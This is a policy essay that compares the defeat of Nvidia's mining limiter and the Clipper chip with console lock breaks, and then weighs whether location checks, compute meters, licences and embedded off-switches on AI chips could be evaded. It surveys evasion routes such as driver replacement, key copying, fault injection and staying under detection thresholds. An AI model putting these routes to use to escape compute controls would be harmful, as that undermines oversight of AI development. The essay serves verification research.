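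The Defense Department gave up the LEAF in February 1997, 32 months after Markoff's story. Nextgov's *DOD sinks the Clipper* (1997) reported that the department would remove law-enforcement access from its Fortezza cards, as the Tessera cards were now called, and would most likely replace it with commercial key recovery. The department had pressed civilian agencies for years to adopt escrow, but they were wary of the access it gave police.

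The cards' manufacturers could remove escrow without replacing the chips. In a mailing-list exchange that April, reproduced by Frantz (1997), one participant wrote that existing cards were getting new firmware that did not support the LEAF. Bill Frantz liked the idea that the NSA had found a fatal flaw in the escrow protocol, but he called himself a "wide-eyed optimist", and nobody in the exchange produced evidence. Rescorla (1999) explained on the same list that the cards had always accepted new firmware if it carried a valid signature, so switching off escrow this way required the signing key, which owners did not have.

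Skipjack became public in 1998. The Defense Department used the cipher in its main e-mail network, the Defense Message System, and Crypto-Gram, a newsletter by Bruce Schneier, attributed the release to a shortage of working cards. Most people who needed the system did not have the hardware, and the system could not switch to another cipher. The department could either turn encryption off or put Skipjack into software, where there was little point in keeping it secret. Anyone could now write a program that used Skipjack and sent no LEAF, which the secrecy had been meant to prevent.

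By the end of the decade the government had relaxed its export rules, so companies could sell mass-market products with strong encryption abroad without a special licence. The government had thereby given up its main leverage over manufacturers, and key recovery ended too.

The police seem to have managed without escrow, at least at first. Blaze cited the federal wiretap report for 2010, in which investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 cases and got the evidence every time. He explained that the plain text or the keys are usually on a computer that investigators can reach by other means. The figures may understate the problem, since police have little reason to request a wiretap if they expect encryption to defeat it.

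## What do the two failures share, and are they typical?

Miners regained the full speed of most limited cards 354 days after Nvidia announced them, and Matt Blaze finished his paper on key escrow about a year after the White House announced the Clipper chip. The similar timing is a coincidence. Many miners were losing money every day the limit held, while Blaze was a single researcher with a prototype card.

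The table sets out the two cases. Where the limiter broke is partly an inference, because NiceHash never published its method.

| | Mining limiter | Clipper chip |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposed it | Nvidia, on its own cards | The US government, through a voluntary standard, purchases and export rules |
| Who wanted it gone, and why | Miners, who earned less with it, and the software companies that lived off miners | People who wanted strong encryption that the government could not read |
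| Where it broke | Probably in the driver | In the 16-bit checksum of the LEAF |
| Time to partial defeat | 18 days after launch (Nvidia's own faulty driver); 89 days after the relabelling (about 70 percent of full speed) | No separate stage |
| Time to full defeat | 354 days after the relabelling, for most cards | About a year after the announcement, in one researcher's tests |
| What the finder needed | Skilled programmers; cost unknown | One cryptographer, a workstation and a card from the NSA |
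| What an owner needed | A mining program to download | Altered software, which nobody seems to have distributed, and about 42 minutes per message |
| How the defeat spread | Competing companies matched it within days | A paper and a newspaper story, but no tool |
| Could the maker repair it? | Yes, but owners could refuse the new driver | In later cards, but not in chips already sold |
| Which meaning of "defeated" | A tool, and very probably widespread use among miners | A demonstration |

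Nobody counted how many miners ran unlocked cards. NiceHash claimed to have freed computing power "for millions of people worldwide" in an announcement that The Cryptonomist (2022) reproduced, but that is at most the number of people who owned such cards. The stronger evidence of widespread use is NBMiner's automatic partial unlock, which miners got just by updating their software.

### What the attacks had in common

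None of the known attacks required an owner to open a chip. Blaze sent commands through the card's standard interface and later called the search for a valid LEAF "a very low barrier even in 1993". Owners of mining-limited cards changed a driver or ran a mining program. The designers had also built protections that were harder to defeat, such as a chip that resisted dissection and encrypted firmware on the graphics card, but the attackers apparently bypassed them.

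The full unlock probably worked by tampering with Nvidia's driver, though this is a guess. NiceHash's program unlocked cards without any change to the hardware. Club386's *NiceHash LHRv3 unlock sets free GeForce RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12GB* reports that the version that reached 90 percent of full mining speed on those two cards needed Nvidia's driver 512.15 or newer, and that Nvidia's later driver 512.95 stopped an unlock built by NiceHash's competitor NebuTech. Both facts suggest that the unlock depended on the driver. NiceHash also promised that this version would no longer crash Windows. Tampering with a driver can easily crash the whole system, which ordinary programs rarely do, but miners who push their cards' memory too hard get the same crashes.

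These clues concern the software on owners' computers and don't show how NiceHash's engineers learned what to write. The engineers may have taken cards apart or read the code that Lapsus$ had published. If so, someone did the work of getting past Nvidia's protection once, and a free download spared every other owner from repeating it.

Both attacks were class breaks, since a method found by one person could work for every owner. In an essay on hardware limits for AI chips, Rohlf (2024) argues that a limit must be extremely costly to defeat, and that the cost must at least grow with each additional device. Neither the Clipper chip nor the mining limiter met that standard.

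NiceHash gave away its program but kept the method secret, and it advertised that owners of limited cards would earn more with the program than with any similar one. Blaze published his method but distributed no tool. Executives in parts of AT&T could not understand why one of the company's own researchers would publish the method, but the managers of Bell Laboratories defended him.

Both makers also contributed to the failure, Nvidia by releasing a faulty driver and the NSA by giving Blaze a card and letting him publish his findings. The weak points, Clipper's short checksum and the limiter's high trigger, seem to have come from a wish to avoid inconveniencing honest users.

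### Why Clipper has no measured time to defeat

Measuring how long a restriction holds in the field requires many owners with a reason to defeat it, and Nvidia's limiter had them. An RTX 3080 Ti earned $3.50 a day at full speed in May 2022, so recovering the last quarter of that speed was worth about 88 cents a day, or $875 a day for someone with 1,000 cards. Every company that sold mining software knew its customers would switch to whichever program recovered the most speed.

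Hardly anyone owned a Clipper chip, and people who feared a wiretap could use free encryption software instead, whereas a miner with a limited card could get its full speed only by defeating the limiter. Most criticism of key escrow at the time was political or concerned classified details. Blaze chose to study the LEAF because it raised a question his new card could help answer, not because he wanted to escape a wiretap.

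The year between the announcement and his paper therefore mostly reflects how long it took for an outsider with a programmable card to ask that question. By his own account, the experiments that followed were simple. If the NSA had not shared its prototypes, there might have been no public demonstration of the flaw before the Defense Department dropped the LEAF in 1997. Someone might now cite the chip as a restriction that held for nearly four years, though that figure would be just as uninformative as the one year.

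### Other locked devices

Both cases are well known because the restrictions failed. A limit that owners never beat, or never bothered to attack, gets little coverage, so examples picked from memory tend to make such restrictions look weaker than they are. Game consoles offer a partial check on this bias. Their makers lock them so that owners cannot run copied games or unapproved software, and enthusiasts record when each lock failed.

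*Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010) is one such record. It lists 13 consoles, Apple products and other devices, and gives the time to the first break for 12 of them. Seven were broken within four months, including the iPad in one day and the first iPhone in 11 days. Four more took up to a year. The only pay-television device, the dbox2 receiver, took three months. Steil wrote that the people who broke it wanted to run Linux on it, and that decoding TV channels without paying was a side effect. Some of his readers thought piracy was the real motive.

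The limiter was partly unlocked after 89 days and fully unlocked after 354, well within the range of this list. By this measure, Nvidia did about as well as most makers of consumer devices that many people wanted to unlock.

Sony's PlayStation 3, which lasted about four years before it was hacked, is the exception on Steil's list. He attributed this to Sony letting owners install Linux, which removed the hackers' usual reason to attack. Sony left Linux support out of a new model in September 2009, and in April 2010 removed it from older consoles whose owners accepted an update. In *Console Hacking 2010*, bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), members of the group fail0verflow, counted only 12 months between Sony closing the console and hackers defeating its security. They said they attacked it because Sony had removed Linux, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in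 response to OtherOS removal*.

This explanation is plausible but not well established. The first working product, a USB device on sale from August 2010, let owners play copied games, and several of Steil's readers doubted that anyone could have developed it in the four months after the April update. Steil was also making the case that makers should support Linux or expect hackers to add it. He conceded to his audience that "Correlation is not causation", according to a transcript on Justia, a website of legal documents.

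Sony also made a serious mistake by using the same random number for every signature instead of a fresh one each time. Prado's *Breaking the console* explains that this let outsiders calculate the company's private key and sign software as Sony.

Nvidia also made the main chip of the Nintendo Switch, which went on sale in 2017. In 2018 Kate Temkin and a team called ReSwitched disclosed a flaw in the chip's boot ROM, the first code a device runs when it starts. The factory writes this code permanently into the chip, so Nintendo could correct the flaw only in later hardware. Every console with the original chip remains vulnerable.

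### Restrictions that held for years

Microsoft's Xbox One, on sale from 2013, resisted attack for far longer than anything on Steil's list. Tony Chen, one of its engineers, described the design in a 2019 talk. Microsoft assumed that the console's owner would attack it and could read or replace anything outside the main chip. It wanted a successful modification to cost more than ten games, or about $600, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), so the aim was to make an attack not worth the money rather than impossible. Microsoft also protected each layer of software separately and kept changing the keys, so that an attacker who broke one version could not automatically read the next, as RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains.

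The first break of the Xbox One's boot ROM became public in March 2026, more than 12 years after the console's launch, according to Pure Xbox (2026). The researcher Markus Gaasedelen attacked the chip physically. Microsoft cannot block the attack with an update, but it works only on early versions of the console. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* (2026) estimated that the attack succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, even after extensive tuning, and judged that most development teams could not repeat it.

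So far the attack has only been demonstrated. TechSpot (2026) mentions speculation that someone will build a small add-on chip to automate it, but expects little harm to Microsoft because newer consoles have largely replaced the Xbox One. Researchers had already attacked part of the console's ordinary software in 2024, as Prado notes, so by a strict count the first public break came about 11 years after the console's release.

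Whether such failures are typical depends on which part of a device is attacked, as Apple's iPhones show. Hackers have often found flaws in the phones' ordinary software, which Apple can correct with updates. Public breaks of the boot ROM are much rarer, with one in 2010 and the next in 2019, according to Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019). The 2019 attack worked on every model from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X, so the boot ROM had held for about eight years on the oldest of these models and for less than two on the newest.

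In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published a working attack on the next two generations, which use Apple's A12 and A13 chips (MacRumors, *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit*, 2026). Phones with these chips first went on sale in 2018 and 2019. The attack requires physical possession of the phone and does not directly break the Secure Enclave, which guards passcodes and encrypted data, according to Gizchina's *Apple's Newest Unpatchable Exploit Hits iPhone XR to iPhone 11* (2026). Phones with the A14 or a later chip are not vulnerable.

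| Device | On sale | First public break | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPad | 2010 | 2010 | 1 day |
| First iPhone | 2007 | 2007 | 11 days |
| dbox2 television receiver | 2000 | Not stated | 3 months |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | About 2006 | 12 months |
| Nintendo Switch | 2017 | 2018 | About 1 year |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 2010 | About 4 years |
| iPhones with the A12 chip, boot ROM only | 2018 | June 2026 | Nearly 8 years |
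| Xbox One | 2013 | 2024 (part of the software); March 2026 (boot ROM) | About 11 years; over 12 years |

### How far to trust these times

The times range from one day to more than 12 years, and averaging them would be a mistake. Hackers compiled much of the record, and they wrote down the devices that interested them. Their interest also varies a good deal. A member of fail0verflow at first dismissed the PlayStation 4 as "a glorified PC" but had changed his mind two years later, according to fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2015*. Time that passes while nobody is trying to break a lock is weak evidence of the lock's strength.

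A list of breaks leaves out devices that nobody has broken, which makes restrictions look weaker than they are. The PlayStation 3 was one such device in 2007, when Steil's list marked it "not yet", and the Xbox One's boot ROM was another until recently. Secret breaks have the opposite effect, making restrictions look stronger. Companies that unlock phones for the police, and governments that read the contents of phones, have good reason to keep a working method quiet, so the eight years before the A12 chip was publicly broken are only an upper limit on the time until its first break.

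It is also unclear what should count as a break. Steil's figure of 12 months for the Xbox 360 counts the first attack that let owners run their own software. Hackers had separately modified its disc drive in 2006 to accept copied games, the use Microsoft most wanted to prevent. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, counted the PlayStation 4 as uncracked after almost six years, yet Prado lists several published attacks that let its owners run unauthorised software. The PlayStation 5 is just as hard to classify. Notebookcheck reports that someone published what appear to be secret keys from its boot ROM on 31 December 2025, but the keys alone do not unlock a console.

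Few owners may use a break, even an early one. Steil lists Nintendo's Wii as broken after one month. Four years after the console's launch, bushing and colleagues counted about one million users of the Homebrew Channel, the main program for running unofficial software on it, among 73 million consoles. That is about 1.4 percent, though it leaves out people who only modified their disc drives to play copied games. Prado notes that the owner of an unlocked PlayStation 4 loses access to Sony's online service, a deterrent that works without any lock. Nvidia had nothing similar to take away from miners.

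Some restrictions may have lasted a long time because they were better designed, or because people had less motive to break them. The Xbox One supports the first explanation, since its makers planned for a hostile owner from the beginning and the eventual break was physical and difficult. The PlayStation 3 supports the second, since its signatures were already faulty while it was still thought secure. With so few cases, and with popular consoles attracting both the most careful designers and the most determined hackers, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Both worked against Nvidia's limiter, because miners could earn more every day by beating it and Nvidia had left much of the enforcement to a driver that they could replace.

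## Would limits built into AI chips fail in the same ways?

In early August 2025 Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber, opposing proposals to build kill switches into AI chips. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a device remotely. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reported that some policymakers wanted such switches in exported American chips. Reber cited the Clipper chip as a historical warning, writing that it "represented everything wrong with built-in backdoors".

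The grant-maker Longview Philanthropy used Nvidia's mining limiter to argue the opposite. Its call for research proposals, apparently from the spring of 2025, offered between $2 million and $10 million for work on hardware-enabled mechanisms. Longview cited the limiter and the iPhone's block on unapproved apps as examples of rules that hardware already enforces, and concluded that similar systems could verify how people use AI chips.

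Neither side describes its example quite accurately. Reber wrote that researchers had found flaws in Clipper that could let malicious parties tamper with the software, but Blaze's attack blocked government access without exposing anyone's messages. Frankel and Yung's squeezing attack comes closer to Reber's description, because a criminal could use it to attach an innocent caller's LEAF to another conversation. Reber's warning that escrow created a central target was more accurate, and Blaze thought the same about the database of keys.

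The risks to owners also differ. Clipper gave the government a way to decrypt people's calls, so a thief with the keys could have listened in. A kill switch lets its controller stop a chip, so a thief who gained control of one could shut down a hospital's computers without learning anything about the patients. Reber fairly compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

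Longview did not mention that miners had got around Nvidia's limiter, or that Nvidia appears to have dropped it in 2022. It also credited "standard hardware security features" with enforcing the limit, although owners could lift it by changing a driver. The limiter does show that a chip designer can restrict one use of a mass-market product while leaving most other uses alone, but it is poor evidence that such a restriction will last. Longview did not claim that such mechanisms would be unbreakable, and it offered to pay people to attack them.

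Reber did not mention the limiter, though his own company had imposed it on its customers. He objected to controls "beyond user control" and praised software that works with the user's knowledge and consent. Buyers of the relabelled cards knew about the limiter, but Nvidia did not intend them to be able to turn it off.

### Pressure from Beijing and Washington

Nvidia had commercial reasons to deny publicly that its chips contained hidden controls. Chinese officials had warned the company in 2025 against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to the news site Vietnam Star. Executives had similarly feared in 1994 that foreign customers would avoid telephones whose keys were held in Washington. The comparison with Clipper is strongest here, because a buyer who distrusts the American government has reason to avoid a chip that Washington can switch off, however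 well its designers have protected the switch.

U.S. Senator Tom Cotton and colleagues introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips to China. The Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

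The requirement is looser than that summary suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year after the Act became law to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a periodic audit, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on surprise.

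The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the House bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the story.

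By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final version. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that this greatly improved the Act's chances. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

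The Act would reveal where chips are but would not disable any found in the wrong place (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026). Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect.

Nvidia introduced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. In November 2026 it reportedly made enrolment a condition for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that this status brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November Nvidia said it would also require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software and verify their chips' location and identity for American government audits, but it gave no starting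 date. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

### Verifying location

The simplest limit on an AI chip is on its location. Satellite positioning is a poor way to check this, because an owner can feed a chip false signals. Longview favours measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the chip's reply arrives within five milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places narrows the area further. Longview wanted a margin of error of 100 to 500 kilometres, which is often enough to identify the country,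 but not near a border.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, found that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Infobae reports that the centre also found pings to be the cheapest of the Act's options.

An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer, because no signal travels faster than light. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai needs at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore through fibre. However, the owner could copy the chip's secret key to another device in Singapore, which would then answer in the chip's place. The check therefore depends on the owner being unable to extract the key, and Longview listed resistance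 to key extraction as an open question.

An early prototype that Longview described also trusted the host computer's central processor, which the owner controls, so it had the same weakness as the mining limiter. Longview suggested having the AI chip sign its own replies, so that altered software on the host could delay a reply but not forge one.

Fleet Intelligence also runs on the customer's machines. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that reads data from the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. On Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the system can also confirm cryptographically that the components are genuine and correctly configured. A smuggler can choose not to install the program, but Nvidia can still find an authorised customer who cannot account for all the chips it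 bought, which may be enough to expose a reseller.

The government also tried to spread Clipper by letting companies that used the chip export their encryption. Few companies wanted that reward, but cloud companies badly want Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia has more leverage than the government had in 1993. Nvidia has less control over customers who buy through an intermediary.

Knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any. The Commerce Department introduced rules on such remote access in November 2026, but pinging a chip to check its location cannot enforce them.

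### Counting computation

A second kind of mechanism would report how much computing a chip has done. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to tell the government about any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Outsiders currently have to take such reports mostly on trust. CNAS proposes using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the chip that the rest of the computer cannot alter, to sign a statement about the work. An auditor could then verify the amount of computation, or which data the developer used, without seeing the data or the model.

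Unlike the limiter, a meter doesn't have to identify what a chip is doing, but a rule about training runs applies to many chips at once. A run of 10^26 operations spread over 100,000 chips comes to 10^21 on each, and no single meter can show that they worked on the same model. Someone has to add up the counts and know which chips the developer connected. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between chips so that the connections can be verified. Developers also repeat some operations, for instance to check results, so auditors have to decide whether to count the repeats.

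A signed count could fail as the LEAF did. A valid signature would show that a chip had produced a number, but not that its meter had counted everything, just as a correct checksum did not prove that a LEAF held a usable key. The government examined a LEAF only during a wiretap, after the call had begun. An auditor, by contrast, would expect regular reports from every registered chip and could compare them with the data centre's electricity use. The auditor would notice a missing or implausible report early, as long as they knew that the chip existed.

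### Recognising training

A restriction that slowed only AI training would be the nearest equivalent of Nvidia's mining limiter, and it seems to be the least developed of these ideas. The 2026 paper on throttling mentioned earlier leaves open how a chip would detect misbehaviour. Longview asked for research on sensors that would measure power use, electromagnetic emissions or heat to tell training apart from inference (running a finished model).

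*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several unsolved problems that a recogniser would face. One is working out what a program is doing even if its author has disguised it. Another is predicting how much power a given workload should draw, so that an unexplained surplus would reveal hidden work.

Nvidia's task in 2021 was easier than detecting AI training, because miners could not alter Ethash the way developers can alter their training methods. Training is also hard to distinguish from inference, since reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, consists largely of running the model and scoring its answers. A detector would either disrupt ordinary AI services by reacting to inference or miss part of the training by ignoring it.

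The designer would also have to choose a trigger level, as Nvidia did. If developers could stay just below it and keep 70 percent of a chip's speed, as NBMiner's users did, they would need only about 43 percent more chips to make up for the lost speed. If the limit halved each chip's speed, they would need twice as many chips, which a government with a large stock might accept.

A cap on how many chips can work together would avoid most of the guessing, because the chip would enforce a number it can check. Large training runs need very fast connections between chips, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted links could limit how many chips the owner can join. Developers might respond by spreading training over many small groups of chips joined by slower links, and Baker and colleagues include such scattered groups among the things a verifier must look for.

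Chip companies may have their own reasons to restrict linking. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought gaming cards in bulk and linked them for AI training, against Nvidia's terms of service, because the cards cost less than data-centre chips. A restriction on linking would protect the more expensive product, much as the mining limiter kept miners' cards out of the gaming market. The designer would then have a motive to repair the restriction, at least while the two products competed.

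### Operating licences

With an operating licence, the issuer rather than the chip determines how the owner may use the chip, perhaps after an inspection.

CNAS wants every high-performance data-centre chip to have a security module that would block the chip if its firmware, its software or a required licence was invalid or out of date. Nvidia could not stop miners from keeping the old driver after it repaired the limiter, but under CNAS's scheme a chip would stop working if its owner refused a security update.

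The check is also much stronger than Clipper's, which a rogue program could pass by guessing 16 bits. At the key lengths in common use, the best known method for forging a digital signature on an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps, which is impractical no matter how many cards are used.

Length is only part of the improvement. A licensed chip holds only a public key, so an attacker who opened it would find no shared secret like Clipper's family key. The chip can also check whether the issuer approved its request, whereas a receiving Clipper chip could not check the session key inside a LEAF.

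The issuer's private key is the one remaining secret, and Reber's warning about single points of failure applies to it. A thief with the key could license any number of chips. Even large companies face this risk. Hackers stole a large amount of data from Nvidia in 2022, and Sony's mistake with random numbers gave away the key to the PlayStation 3. If the issuer instead lost every copy of its key, all the chips would stop working for good when their licences expired.

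Writing the year before Reber, CNAS anticipated the charge that licences are a backdoor and argued that on-chip governance does not require secretly monitoring users or creating an insecure way into the hardware. A licence that the buyer knows about is different from a hidden switch, but openness would not reassure a foreign government that the issuer would keep renewing licences during a political dispute.

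CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the features such limits need. They mainly lacked physical protection, which CNAS expected the leading firms to take between 18 months and four years to add. It recommended starting with licences in the firmware of exported chips, then making the hardware tamper-evident, and only later relying on the hardware without inspections. The existing features would need hardening first, because researchers have published attacks on the security features of current AI chips and the servers around them.

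### Thousands of small off-switches

The engineer James Petrie had earlier proposed a licence in firmware as the fastest option. He concedes that a sophisticated attacker could defeat it by a physical attack on a single point. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Every block would control some simple but essential operation nearby, such as a piece of addition or the routing of data, and would work as follows:

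1. When the chip starts, the block's usage allowance is zero and its operation is blocked.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number for one-time use, called a nonce. The owner passes the nonce to the licence issuer.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and increases its allowance.
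5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working again.

The chip stops by default because an "off" signal may not reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

A defender usually has to stop every attack, because one success is enough for the attacker. Petrie wants to reverse this by forcing an attacker to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control, since a chip with a few faulty parts gives wrong results. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

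Nonces protect against an owner reusing an old licence. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block a day for five years, and puts the chance that a new nonce matches an old one at about 1 in 10^25. These figures multiply to 3.65 trillion licences, but he gives ten times as many, apparently by mistake, so the correct chance is even smaller.

Several of the attacks that Petrie considers resemble events in the older cases.

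| Attack on the off-switches | Nearest event in the older cases | Petrie's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing an old licence | Blaze's card rejected LEAFs from earlier session keys | A new nonce for each licence |
| Running work only on parts of the chip that no block controls | Mining programs stayed below the limiter's trigger | Auditors check that every path passes through several blocks |
| Disturbing the chip's voltage, or firing a laser at it, to skip a check | The 2026 attack on the Xbox One | Thousands of separate circuits, random timing and detectors |
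| Rewiring the chip with an ion beam | None known | Parts too small for most such tools, with security and essential circuits side by side |
| Stealing the issuer's key | The 2022 theft from Nvidia, though not of a licensing key | Several parties must sign together, and each batch of chips has its own key |
| Secretly altering the design at the factory | None known | Inspectors dissect and photograph a sample of finished chips |
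| Finding a weakness in the cryptography | The 16-bit checksum | Blocks that use different methods |

The attack on the Xbox One, which succeeded about once in 10,000 attempts, gives some idea of what the repetition might achieve. If each attempt could affect only one block, an attacker would need some ten million attempts for a chip with 1,000 blocks, and would then have to start again on the next chip. Petrie's design would make a class break by physical means very expensive. It offers less protection against a logical mistake that all the blocks share, which is why he wants several designs on the same chip.

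One of his additional designs uses no cryptography, so an attacker could try to guess a licence, as Blaze guessed LEAFs. Each block would store 10,000 secret bits, and every monthly licence would have to state the 50 selected by the nonce. After five years, someone who had recorded all the licences would know at most half of the bits, or about 25 of the 50 in a typical request. Guessing the other 25 would take about 33.5 million tries, roughly a year at one try a second.

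This estimate treats every request as equally hard. For some nonces, the attacker would already know most of the requested bits, and an attacker who could keep requesting new nonces until an easy one came up would finish much sooner. Petrie could prevent this by limiting how often a block issues a nonce. Even without that limit, a successful guess would unlock one block for about a month, whereas Blaze's kept the government from reading a whole message.

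Petrie's paper is a proposal and reports no tests of a finished block. He expects new chips to take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the old ones. The leading chip designers would have to cooperate, and a fault in the blocks could stop legitimate work. Sending out the nonces would release about 10 kilobytes from a data centre each time, which could worry operators who keep their computers disconnected from the internet to prevent leaks.

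### Which attackers?

The main threat Petrie considers is a secret, non-state project with a budget of about a billion dollars and expert staff that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. He calls the case of a government openly attacking its own chips "ambitious". Such a government may have helped to design or manufacture the chips, and its intelligence agencies may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

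Longview draws a similar line using CNAS's three kinds of adversary. It thinks verifiers can check ordinary companies' behaviour without special hardware, and that nobody is likely to stop a hostile state that does not mind being caught. It calls the group in between, covert violators, the "sweet spot" for technical measures.

Neither old case tested a restriction against an opponent like this. Blaze had a workstation and a card, and the mining programmers worked for small companies. Their success shows that even attackers with modest resources can defeat a weak check or an exposed driver. It is little guide to how Petrie's blocks would fare against a billion-dollar project, because nobody is known to have spent close to that on defeating either device. After an open breach of an agreement between governments, the opponent would be the kind that both Petrie and Longview are least confident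 of stopping.

### Separate verification hardware

A verifier could also leave the AI chips as they are and put its own equipment around them. In a RAND working paper not yet peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, based on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. The first uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices: network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that record physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

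Under the sensor approach, a developer would declare its work, and a small group of trusted computers would repeat parts of it to see whether the results matched. Power readings would then show whether the declared work accounted for everything the data centre had done. The trusted computers and the power sensors would need physical protection, and the parties would have to inspect them together so that each side could trust them.

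Baker and colleagues are wary of relying on the AI chips themselves. On-chip features could in principle give the most complete view of what a chip is doing, but they face unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one party does not trust. Owners might have to replace chips that turn out to be insecure, as with Clipper. Engineers could instead design a separate device mainly for security, fit it to chips already in use, and replace it if someone found a flaw.

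A verifier would also have less reason to fear a driver swap like the one that defeated Nvidia's limiter, because the owner would have no right to change the software on the verifier's device. But the owner would still control the building, the electricity and the programs that the device observes, so cheating would probably shift towards manipulating what it observes. Baker and colleagues list detecting programs and data written to fool partial repetition as an open research problem, which is similar to the trouble Nvidia had in recognising mining.

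Longview wants to combine separate hardware with enforcement. It proposed funding an organisation to build "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a secure processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure would monitor an AI chip and apply the rules the parties had agreed. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any device that both verifies and enforces, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. That requirement would partly address Reber's fear of one party controlling enforcement.

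Separate hardware is not ready either. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could probably get around both the on-chip and off-chip methods until research and infrastructure improve substantially, and they recommend pilot projects and organised attempts to break the designs. The methods that rely on people need the least preparation, but how well they work depends on how many staff know about a violation and how loyal they are.

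## How much time would a limit on AI chips add before an agreement could be broken?

A state that wants to break an agreement by unlocking its AI chips has to find a method that defeats the limit, apply it to every chip it needs, and then run the forbidden computation. Reports of how long a restriction lasted usually count only the time spent finding a method. By that measure, the mining limiter lasted about 14 months, from the first sale of the RTX 3060 to the full unlock. Each miner could then apply the method in the time a download takes.

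Those 14 months would not automatically count towards breakout time, which starts with the first overt breach. A state can search for a way to unlock the chips beforehand, using a few of its own in a laboratory that inspectors don't visit. Breakout time is the time the state needs after the breach to finish the search, unlock the chips and complete the run. A state that has already finished the search in secret needs time only for the last two.

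An agreement could forbid searching for flaws in chips, but the ban would be hard to enforce because defenders also look for flaws to improve the chips. CNAS recommends public prizes for people who find them. A state that secretly prepared a way to defeat the limit would have to keep it working. If chips had to accept updates, as CNAS proposes, the state would have to test its method against every update and every new chip model, and sometimes start again.

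A state may also be able to prepare openly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that many treaties let members withdraw after a notice period, and that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could use its last months to prepare.

### An invented example

Suppose a state has 100,000 AI chips and needs all of them for 90 days to complete a forbidden training run. These figures, and the working times below, are invented to show how the parts add up.

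If the bypass is software, the state's engineers can send it to every chip in about a day, much as they install ordinary updates. If technicians have to open each server and alter the chips, at two hours a chip, the work takes 200,000 hours. With eight-hour days, 200 technicians would finish in 125 days if they work every day, as the table assumes, or in 25 weeks with weekends off.

| Invented case | Days to find a method after the breach | Days to unlock the chips | Days to run | Total |
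|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
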